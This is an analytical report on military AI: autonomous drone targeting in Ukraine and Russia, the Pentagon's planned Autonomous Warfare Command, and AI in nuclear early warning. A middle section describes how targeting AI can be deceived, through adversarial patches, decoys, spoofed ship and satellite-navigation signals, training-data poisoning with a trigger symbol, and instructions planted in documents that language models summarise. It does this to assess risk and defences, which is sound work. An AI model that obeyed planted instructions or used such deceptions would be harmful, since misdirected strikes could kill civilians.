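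Terminal guidance gets around the small jammers by having the drone fly the last stretch itself. The pilot finds a truck while the drone is still outside the jammed area and flips a switch. In a version that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, a red square then marks the truck on the screen. One algorithm tracks the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. At 100 km/h, the drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and it can continue the attack even if the pilot loses the video feed.

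CSIS puts the hit rate at about 10–20% without such guidance and 70–80% with it. It also reports that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 15% hit rate means nearly seven drones per hit on average and a 75% rate means 1.3. But they come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance modules, rather than from a controlled trial.

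The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without help. Kirichenko (2025) gives the same starting range and a rate of around 80% with AI, so the software may only double a good pilot's hits. "Hit" is also a loose term, since operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable radius, not on a tank's weakest spot. Makers advertise guidance that can hit vehicles moving at 64 or 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

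In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that Ukraine's armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It is unclear whether they reached that share.

### From steering to choosing

The next step after terminal guidance is software that marks everything in the video that looks like a tank or a truck, so the pilot can approve a target. In the step after that, the software selects the target and attacks without the pilot's approval, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. This last step may take little new engineering, because a program that can draw a box around a tank can also steer the drone towards the box with the highest confidence score.

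Jamming encourages armies to let software choose targets when the jammer's range is longer than the distance at which the drone can recognise a target. CSIS reports that recognition software works from about 1 km away in combat, and from up to 2 km in ideal conditions. If a jammer covers 300 metres, the pilot has about 700 metres in which to choose a target. If it covers 5 km, the link fails before any target is visible, and terminal guidance is useless because the pilot hasn't chosen a target for it to follow. The army then has to find another kind of link, give up the attack, or let the software choose the target.

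This applies mainly to targets that move or whose exact position is unknown. An oil refinery doesn't move, so a planner can choose it weeks ahead. Ukraine's long-range drones navigate through jamming by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching pictures of terrain in the 1980s.

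### What each side had reached by 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that both sides in the war in Ukraine were adding limited machine-learning functions to drones while still working towards full autonomy. A year later, terminal guidance and automatic target recognition were routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS's more recent paper on autonomy. In June 2026, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones to the target area by hand.

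Some Ukrainian drones can do more. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade have described using the Bumblebee, a drone made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that it can pick out a particular target, lock on and strike, with or without a pilot and under jamming. This is good evidence that the Bumblebee is used in combat, but it doesn't show how often the brigade lets it attack without a pilot.

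The boldest Ukrainian claim is drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account to *New Scientist* of an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions with no video or control link, programmed to attack whatever they recognised, and hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* notes that his statements are the only evidence for the attack. An older report about Kargu-2 drones in Libya is also disputed. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets.

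For Russia, the best evidence comes from a strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the station, but its software, trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the final target. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

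Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives reasons to think nobody was flying the drone. It was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and the drones of this type that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of object to attack.

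The missing antennas are strong evidence that the drone had no pilot. They are weaker evidence that the software chose the target, since a drone can also fly to a stored picture of one particular building chosen by a person. The evidence that the software chose the target comes from its code, which only Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined the wreckage have described. The reporters photographed modules from two other drones, not from the one that killed the three people. The case is also borderline under the definition, because a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there.

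Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, has acknowledged that Russia is ahead in autonomous drones. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet RT, reports that he named the V2U and the new Molniya as autonomous and said Ukraine does not yet use such technology on a large scale. RT had a clear reason to publicise this, but an adviser has little reason to invent a weakness on his own side, unless he wants more funding for drones.

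Russia and Ukraine both use many drones with terminal guidance and have software that recognises targets. Since about May 2026, Russia has very probably used in combat drones that select their own targets, and Ukraine has probably tried them on a smaller scale. Founders Pledge calls "slaughterbots" a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields, which seems premature if the word means drones that choose whom to kill.

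### What holds it back

Fibre-optic drones offer another way around jamming, and they keep a human pilot in control. The drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies and sends video and receives commands through it, so radio jamming has no effect. Both sides use these drones widely. The spool adds weight and limits range, and the cable can snag or break, but within the cable's range, these drones remove most of the reason to let software choose targets.

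Recognition is also unreliable. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and camouflage the real ones. CSIS reports that AI can identify some decoys and camouflaged weapons, but only if developers keep retraining it on recent footage. Drones are cheap enough to waste on decoys, though, so decoys may push armies to build better software more than to keep pilots.

Cost is a weaker obstacle than the price of the hardware suggests, because guidance lowers the cost of each hit. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100. Suppose the drone costs $500. At the reported 15% hit rate without guidance, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module and raising the hit rate to 75% lowers that to $800, and even a $300 computer like the one in the Molniya would lower it to about $1,070 at the same hit rate. The hardware would pay for itself unless the reported hit rates are badly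 wrong.

Commanders have more reason to worry that autonomous drones will attack their own troops. Both armies drive Soviet-designed tanks and carry similar rifles. RT's article quotes Beskrestnov as saying that Russian software can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon, but a weapon does not show which side the soldier is on. An army can limit such drones to areas where it has no troops, but this is difficult during an assault, when the two sides are mixed together.

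Ukraine's defence ministry also prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets, according to UNITED24 Media, and CSIS found that humans in Ukraine's forces firmly controlled decisions to attack. Automation bias is less of a worry here than with software like Maven, because a pilot who uses terminal guidance finds the target unaided. A bigger problem is that the tests in Crimea seem hard to reconcile with the ministry's rule. The Fourth Law's communications director told LB.ua that nobody can stop the development of these drones any more, though the company has a commercial interest in that being true.

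### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

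Despite the name, the mission statement in the memo is mostly about quantity. It includes the phrases "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", but nothing about who will choose the targets. The funding also suggests a focus on quantity. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body that buys drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and its 2027 budget request was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS.

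Using large numbers of drones also pushes armies towards autonomy, even where nobody is jamming. CSIS estimates that a single FPV strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosives and a commander who approves the attack. An army could not staff 10,000 drones in the air at once that way. It would want one person to supervise many drones, and that person could not look closely at every target. The command is therefore decent evidence that the United States expects to depend on large numbers of drones, and weaker evidence that it has decided to let them choose what to attack.

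### How such drones could kill the wrong people

A pilot who loses the radio link to a drone can't call off its attack. If the pilot locks on to a truck from 1 km away and the signal then drops, a drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 36 seconds to arrive, and nobody can stop it if a bus pulls up beside the truck. A drone with no antenna can't be called off at any point in its flight, which would last 18 minutes at that speed if the target were 30 km away. But terminal guidance can prevent accidental deaths, because a jammed drone without it may come down anywhere.

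The Zaporizhzhia strike only partly illustrates the danger. The drone missed its target and nobody could correct it, but its operators had aimed it at a petrol station in a city, where they could expect to kill civilians. So the deaths are poor evidence about accidents. If the drone had hit the propane tanks, it might well have killed more people.

Software that selects people or vehicles can also mistake civilians for soldiers. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian targeting module called ZIR can recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, tanks and artillery. Soldiers at the front drive civilian cars, but it is hard to tell from a camera image whether the people inside are soldiers or a family leaving town. Software that recognises soldiers by their weapons can mistake a farmer carrying a long tool for a soldier, or fail to recognise that a soldier is trying to surrender if he has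 not yet dropped his rifle.

How often this kills civilians depends a lot on where the drone flies. Suppose the software correctly flags 95% of armed soldiers and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. Over a stretch of front with 100 soldiers and ten civilians, it would flag 95 soldiers and 0.1 civilians on average. Over a town with ten soldiers and 10,000 civilians, it would flag between nine and ten soldiers and about 100 civilians, so more than 90% of the people it flagged would be civilians. Patriot had the same problem in 2003, when friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Good results near the front line are therefore weak evidence that the same drone would be safe to use over a city.

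Software updates could cause the repeated errors that Scharre warned about. Developers retrain their models often to keep up with camouflage, and each update could introduce a new error. Suppose an army launches 1,000 self-selecting drones a day, 0.5% of them attack civilians by mistake, and each of those attacks kills one person. The drones would kill 100 civilians in 20 days. If an update made the software mistake tractors for armoured vehicles and raised the error rate to 5%, they would kill that many in two days.

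Pilots watching the video would probably notice attacks on tractors within hours. Without a video link, the army would have to check the sites afterward. After the attack Kokhanovskyy described, operators flew other drones into the area to find out what the first ones had hit. The Ukrainian front uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so 1,000 a day would be a small share of the total. But most civilians have left the areas with the heaviest fighting, so a 5% error rate of this kind is unlikely there.

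If small drones killed three people per strike, as in Zaporizhzhia, it would take 34 mistaken strikes to reach the threshold for a serious military AI accident. The group of six drones that flew there would have killed 18 people at that rate. A single small drone could reach the threshold only by setting off something much larger than its own charge, such as a fuel depot beside housing.

A long-range missile would need no such help if it carried a large warhead and selected a crowded building as its target. The Insider notes that on 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin computer in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. The computer could be there only for navigation, so its presence does not show that the missile chooses its own targets.

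## Can an enemy trick military AI into attacking the wrong target?

Enemies cause some errors in targeting software on purpose. If an army attacks a bus because someone disguised it as a missile launcher, the commander did not mean to kill the passengers, even if the person who disguised it did. A deception that killed 100 people this way would therefore count as a serious military AI accident. Most of the published evidence, however, is about less dangerous deceptions that make software overlook a real target.

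### How to deceive targeting software

Image-recognition software learns to associate patterns of pixels with labels, and some of those patterns mean nothing to a person. Someone with a copy of the software, or of a similar program, can search for a pattern that changes the software's output when printed and placed in view, called an adversarial patch. A person would still recognize a car with one of these patches on its roof, but the software may not.

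A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, is an older and simpler trick. It looks like a real target, so it can fool people as well as software, and its maker does not need to know how the software works.

False position signals can mislead systems that don't observe their target directly. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which has no built-in way to check that a message is true, so an enemy can send false ones. An enemy can also broadcast false satellite-navigation signals that make a ship or drone miscalculate its own position. A drone with the correct coordinates for an arms depot might then fly to the wrong building, or into a neighbouring country. False satellite-navigation signals are common at sea. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes Georgia Tech research that found 22 areas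 where they are concentrated.

An enemy can plant an error in the software before anyone uses it by corrupting its training data. Developers often start from public collections of images that are too large to check by hand. An enemy could add pictures that contain a small symbol and are labeled "military truck". The finished model might then label anything with that symbol as a military truck.

Language models that summarise intelligence can read text written by an enemy. If one person posts under 20 names that a clinic houses a command post, a careless summary might attribute the claim to multiple sources. An enemy can also put instructions in a document, and a model may follow them instead of summarising them. This is a well-known weakness of civilian products, but there is little public evidence about how well military systems resist it.

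### Hiding a target and faking one

An enemy can directly cause an unintended engagement by making a harmless object look like a target, but not by hiding a real one. Hiding a real target protects it from attack, which may lead to the deaths of the other side's soldiers.

Hiding can still put bystanders at risk. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reports that on 27 August the Russian tanker Pirop transmitted one position near the Bosporus and another about 800 km away. Analysts think such tankers do this partly to avoid Ukrainian drones. A drone sent to the false position would probably find empty water, but it might find another ship.

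Armies have used dummy tanks to draw fire since at least the Second World War, usually to make the enemy waste ammunition. Tricking an enemy's AI into attacking civilians would have a political purpose, such as turning the enemy's allies against it. Tricking the AI into attacking a third state's ship or base could bring that state into the war. A militia might also use this kind of deception to get two governments to fight each other.

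There are reasons to doubt many would try this. The deceiver has to put the false signal and the people in the same place without knowing when the enemy will look, and takes the blame if the trick is discovered. It may be easier to park a real launcher beside a crowded building, or to have an informant pass on a false tip. To kill many people, the deceiver would probably have to fool a decision-support system rather than the camera on a small drone.

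Faking a target with ordinary decoys works. For tricks that exploit AI, though, there is much stronger evidence for hiding a target than for faking one. Recent physical tests against overhead cameras mostly try to hide vehicles, and the clearest tests of making software detect something that isn't there involve cars and robots.

### What the experiments found

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested printed patches on the roofs of real cars, filmed from above a side street, with a set-up largely taken from a 2022 study. The attacker had a copy of the basic detector and pictures of the street, but did not know what defences the defender had added. The patch cut the basic detector's average confidence that a car was present from 0.83 to 0.01, far below the 0.5 that usually counts as a detection. Extra training on pictures of the street raised confidence with the patch only to 0.38,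 while a version of the detector that the researchers had hardened against patches stayed at 0.75.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to a drone at roughly 20 to 50 metres. None of the 21 attempts hid the vehicle. The researchers concluded with 95% confidence that the true success rate was below 13.3%, because at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This is probably too confident, since the 21 photographs showed only seven poses, each in three kinds of light. If the three photographs of a pose tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 35%. The physical test doesn't contradict the researchers' simulations, which had given a success rate of 12.1%. The researchers warn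 that the test is not evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

The two results probably differ in part because Wang and colleagues' patch was tuned to one street and one camera position, while the decal had to work on different vehicles from many heights. Height mattered a lot in Shrestha and colleagues' simulations. Against one model, a decal seen from almost directly above succeeded 69% of the time from 19–30 metres but 4% from 50–63 metres.

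*SABER* (2025) describes a physical test of a detector of the kind used in driving software. A patterned object placed near a vehicle made the detector report a second car that did not exist. In another test, the object shifted the reported position of the real vehicle, an error that in a weapon could mean hitting whatever stood next to the target. These are single demonstrations, so they show that the trick is possible but not how often it works.

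*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes adding a false person to the output of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The detector gave the false person an average score of 0.35 in one recording and 0.37 in another, compared with a median of 0.21 for real people in the same recordings. But the attack relies on malware inside the sensor, and a weapon that fires at the false person may not hit anyone.

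The test closest to a wrongful strike took place entirely on a computer. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled those images "military truck". In the most successful version of this attack, the trained model labelled 52% of patched test images as military trucks.

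That version required corrupting 40% of the training images, and the model's score on normal images fell from 94% to about 72%, a drop its developers would probably notice. With 20% of the images corrupted, the attack on the newer of two detectors never succeeded more than 10% of the time. The models also often labelled vehicles as military trucks when there was no patch, apparently because they had become worse at recognising trucks in general rather than learning to respond to the patch. An enemy could not easily direct such errors at a chosen victim, but the errors could still kill civilians if the model were used in battle.

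### How far this carries over to military sensors

These results are most relevant to cheap drones with one ordinary camera. Many military systems also use infrared sensors and radar. A printed pattern changes a truck's colours but not the heat of its engine. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that success against an ordinary camera may be weak evidence that the same attack would work against a system that combines visible and thermal images.

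But combined sensors have their own weaknesses. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack that shifts the infrared evidence of an object so that it no longer lines up with the visible image. The attack works because the software relies on the two matching.

The evidence is thinnest for radar. Synthetic aperture radar uses radio echoes to make images, even at night and through cloud. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated placing four metal reflectors on and around a target. With full knowledge of the recognition model, they fooled it 69% of the time. They note that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on such a radar.

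### Warships that were somewhere else

In June 2021, a live webcam showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen in port overnight at Odessa, Ukraine. At the same time, AIS ship-tracking data showed them sailing to Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea.

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes analyst Bjorn Bergman's search for ship tracks that resembled known fake tracks of Swedish navy ships. He found suspicious tracks for nearly 100 American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. He confirmed 15 as false, mostly by checking satellite pictures and finding no ship where the track had placed one. One suspicious track put the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters near Kaliningrad.

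It is unknown who made the tracks. Bergman warned that they could be used to justify attacking a ship. Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told Euronews (2021) that the faked voyage was probably a warning to the ships' crews, which would mean it was aimed at people rather than software.

Nobody is known to have attacked a ship because of these tracks. Four days after the false voyage ended, the Defender actually sailed past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russia said that it fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, and the Defender continued to Georgia. There is no sign that the false track caused this confrontation. Sidharth Kaushal of the London think tank RUSI told The National that Russia's story made the Royal Navy look provocative and the Russian response look firm. *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*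 (Goward, 2021) reports that on 29 June another false position put the destroyer USS Ross off Sevastopol while it was moored in Odessa.

The tracks might have misled a military that relied on public ship data, but probably not one that checked its own radar. It isn't clear that anyone broadcast them by radio. Organisers of simulated yacht races had earlier fed invented positions straight into a public tracking website, and Bergman suspected that similar software produced the warships' tracks.

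A more recent case came closer to an actual use of force. Around 21 November 2026, tracking sites showed a signal for an Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan, apparently crossing the US blockade line at the Strait of Hormuz. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the monitoring group TankerTrackers revealed within hours that the ship did not exist. The next day President Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". A missile fired at the false position might have hit only water, but a missile that searched for the nearest large ship could have found a real tanker.

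None of these reports links a death to false ship signals, and none of the papers on the experiments cites a confirmed killing caused by deceiving military AI. This is only weak evidence that such a killing has never happened, because an army that was fooled may not know it or may not admit it.

### Defences and their limits

Using several sensors helps most when one trick can't fool them all. Suppose an enemy's fake target can fool a camera 20% of the time and a radar 20% of the time, independently. If an army attacks only when both detect a target, a fake passes 4% of the time instead of 20%. But if the enemy can also hide a real target from each sensor 20% of the time, at least one sensor will miss it 36% of the time, and the army won't attack. An army losing soldiers to hidden launchers may not accept missing that many real targets.

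The 4% also assumes that the sensors fail independently, and an enemy who knows about both will try to fool them together. A disguised bus is a harder problem than a phantom because it has a warm engine and gives a real radar echo. Both sensors correctly detect a large vehicle, and the only error is in identifying its type.

Human review works well when the reviewer has time and a separate source of information. People exposed the Khat Shekan within hours and the Defender's false voyage with a webcam. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. A good decoy can also fool the reviewer, and reviewers may be unable to check the original data. Lemeire and colleagues point out that synthetic aperture radar images are hard for people to interpret, so users are likely to depend on the software that an enemy would attack.

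Adversarial testing means attacking one's own software before an enemy does. When Wang and colleagues designed digital patches specifically to beat their hardened detector, its average confidence fell to 0.62, compared with 0.14–0.30 for the other defences they tested. A stronger version of the attack lowered it to 0.48, just below the usual threshold for a detection. Hardening also made the detector less confident on fast-moving toy cars without a patch, where it scored 0.65 while the unhardened ones scored above 0.9. The tests measured only whether the software still detected a car, so they don't show whether hardening also makes it more difficult to trick a detector into identifying a bus as a launcher.

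Developers can also screen their training data. On pictures of military and civilian vehicles, Liezenga and colleagues' screening program ranked a patched image as more suspicious than a clean one about 94% of the time. But it looks for visible patches, so it would not catch an ordinary photograph of a bus labeled "military truck".

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to trace each claim in a summary to the original report and count 20 copies of one rumour as a single source. This takes analysts' time, which is largely what armies hope to save by using the software.

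## Could a false alarm from AI early warning lead to nuclear use?

A government that believes nuclear weapons will land within minutes may fire its own. Early-warning systems have reported missile attacks that were not happening, without any enemy tampering. The best-documented cases date from 1979 to 1983. People caught the errors each time, usually by checking data that the fault had not affected.

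### A test scenario, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate, explains that American early warning at that time already combined infrared satellites with radars. The system compared any heat signal with those of earlier Soviet launches. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, processed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

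On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a mass Soviet attack because someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Ten fighters took off, and officials took six minutes to rule out an attack, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and found no missiles. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped by making people sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

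At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater found that officers dismissed the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the launches followed no logical pattern, and each command post's display showed a different attack.

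The cause was a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent out messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. It did so again three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like the heat of their engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he had a "funny feeling" about it and reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts in introducing an interview with Paul Scharre. Petrov's superiors could have waited for radar to confirm the launch,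 so Rodriguez probably overstates the danger when she writes that reporting it to them would almost certainly have triggered retaliation. But they had more reason to believe the alarm than American officers did in 1979, because relations with Washington were terrible and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

People disagree about how close these incidents came to war. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to launching in June 1980, while GAO thought the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The senators have a good argument, because American procedure had three levels of conference for assessing a warning, and by then nobody had ever convened the last one, which brings in the president.

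But news of an alarm can also reach a president informally. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says that in November 1979 somebody woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the reported attack was not real. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour.

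### What is known about AI in nuclear command

The Pentagon has said that AI will have a role around nuclear forces, but has said little about what that role is. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command, control and communications, and also integrating AI and autonomous systems (Salem, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*). He listed these separately, so his remark doesn't show that AI is already part of nuclear command. Correll's predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, said in 2024 that AI would improve the command's decisions but must never make them. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a report on AI in the modernisation of nuclear command.

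Russia inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how much a person still has to do to operate it, and there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that would have to navigate by itself over very long distances but would not have to decide whether to start a war.

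China has built infrared satellites and large radars that could let it fire before incoming missiles land, according to the Pentagon's reports on Chinese forces. Maas and colleagues note that Chinese commentators expect AI to improve virtually any military operation, and that people often propose using it for early warning. This suggests that China is at least experimenting with this use, but enthusiasm in military journals is weak evidence of what its command centres use.

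None of the three governments has published enough to show whether its early-warning system uses a learned model or hand-written rules to first identify a heat signal as a missile. Sorting sensor data is probably the most likely use of AI, because it resembles the image recognition that armed forces already do with AI. Scharre expects armed forces to be very conservative about using AI to predict an attack.

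### What an alarm is worth

Whether to believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Ten million such days would include about 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore be correct.

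Suppose a crisis raises the odds of an attack on any given day to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days, there would be about 100 attacks. The same sensors would detect 99 of them and raise about ten false alarms, so an alarm would be right about 91% of the time.

The chance that an alarm is real is *da* / (*da* + *f*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the chance of detecting an attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

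This is why false alarms are most dangerous in a crisis. Officers who assume that a peacetime alarm is a malfunction will nearly always be right. In the crisis, most alarms would be real, so leaders would have good reason to take them seriously. But if leaders launched on every alarm, about one launch in 11 would start a nuclear war by mistake.

The real danger may be greater, because nobody can measure the chance of an attack. If leaders believe the chance is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real rather than the correct 9%. Crises encourage this mistake because each side's precautions, such as starting the engines of nuclear bombers, can look to the other like preparations for an attack.

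Crisis days are rare, but the risk of a false alarm on one accumulates over time. With ten crisis days a year and the same false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one such false alarm over 50 years would be about 39%.

The rate of one false alarm in 1,000 days is only an illustration. Hart and Goldwater's figures show that the real rate depends on what counts as an alarm. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, almost two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events, or about one every 140 days, led to the next level of conference, which brought in senior commanders. One of those four involved real Soviet missiles, fired in training. The table shows how the false-alarm rate affects the chance that an alarm is real, still assuming the system detects 99% of attacks.

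| False alarms | Alarm is real, ordinary day | Alarm is real, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One day in 140 | 0.1% | 58% |
| One day in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| One day in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |

Better software could move a country down the table, but leaders would find the remaining false alarms harder to disbelieve. A leader who would launch only if at least 95% sure of an attack would never launch on an alarm from the middle system alone, even in a crisis. With the best system, the same leader would launch on every alarm during a crisis, including the false ones.

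### Training for an attack that has never happened

Scharre objects to using AI to judge whether an attack is coming mainly because AI is often brittle and there is no training data for a surprise nuclear attack. Developers can test an image classifier on pictures whose contents they know, but they have no similar way to check a program's estimate that there is a 70% chance of attack. Any reasons the program outputs might not reflect how it produced the estimate.

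The shortage of data is worse for some tasks than for others. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and missiles fired in recent wars, so a model can probably learn what a launch looks like. Harmless events are even more plentiful. American officers held 3,703 routine conferences in those 18 months, many of them about natural events or other things the sensors had actually detected. But nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack on a country whose sensors are failing or under attack. Developers have to simulate that, and their simulations include only what they think of.

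Confirming a low false-alarm rate also takes a long time. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one day in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 days without one, or just over eight years. For one day in 10,000, it would take 82 years. Running the software on old recordings is much faster, but they don't include new kinds of missile, new satellites or a crisis unlike the earlier ones.

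Bad data can also distort the estimate, made before any alarm, of how likely an attack is. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Scharre says KGB officers fed the system bogus information because the KGB judged them by how much they reported. A modern version could wrongly raise the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Anyone who trusted that estimate would then treat the next false alarm as 91% likely to be real.

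AI could also make errors harder to recognise. The chip's errors in 1980 were easy to spot because the random 2s did not resemble a plausible Soviet attack. The 1979 test scenario was much more convincing, and officers had to check the sensors to dismiss it. A language model or other generative AI that summarises warnings would probably make mistakes more like the test scenario, with plausible numbers and a coherent story. If the software also merged satellite and radar data into a single confidence score, officers might no longer be able to make the comparison that exposed the earlier errors.

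Petrov's case is less clear. Scharre asks what an AI would have done in his place, and the answer depends on how its developers had trained it. If they had trained it to classify only a massive launch as a first strike, it would have rejected the alarm, as Petrov did, but it would also have rejected a real attack that began with five missiles.

### How AI could reduce the risk

A good classifier would probably have prevented some historical false alarms. In 1960 a radar in Greenland registered the moon rising over Norway as dozens of Soviet missiles, according to Gulf News. Moonrises and sunlight reflecting off clouds are common, so developers could train a model on thousands of examples. Better classification could also reduce missed attacks, and a country that trusts its sensors to detect a real attack has less reason to act on a doubtful signal.

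Faster analysis could give leaders more time. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine can take much less. In 1979, ruling out an attack took six minutes. Software that did the same checks in one minute would have given leaders five more minutes to think or to call Moscow. This helps only if they use the time that way, and planners could instead use it to prepare a faster launch.

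AI might also make surprise attacks harder to prepare in secret. Scharre points out that American intelligence and satellite imagery revealed Russia's build-up before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and AI could make such preparations even easier to spot. Leaders who know that an attack would probably show signs days in advance can be more sceptical of an alarm that comes without any. But using AI to search satellite images could also help one country find another's mobile missile launchers, which would give the second country a reason to fire early in a crisis.

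AI that filters out known harmless events probably reduces the risk if officers can still see the raw data from each kind of sensor. AI that replaces that data with one overall assessment could well increase the risk.

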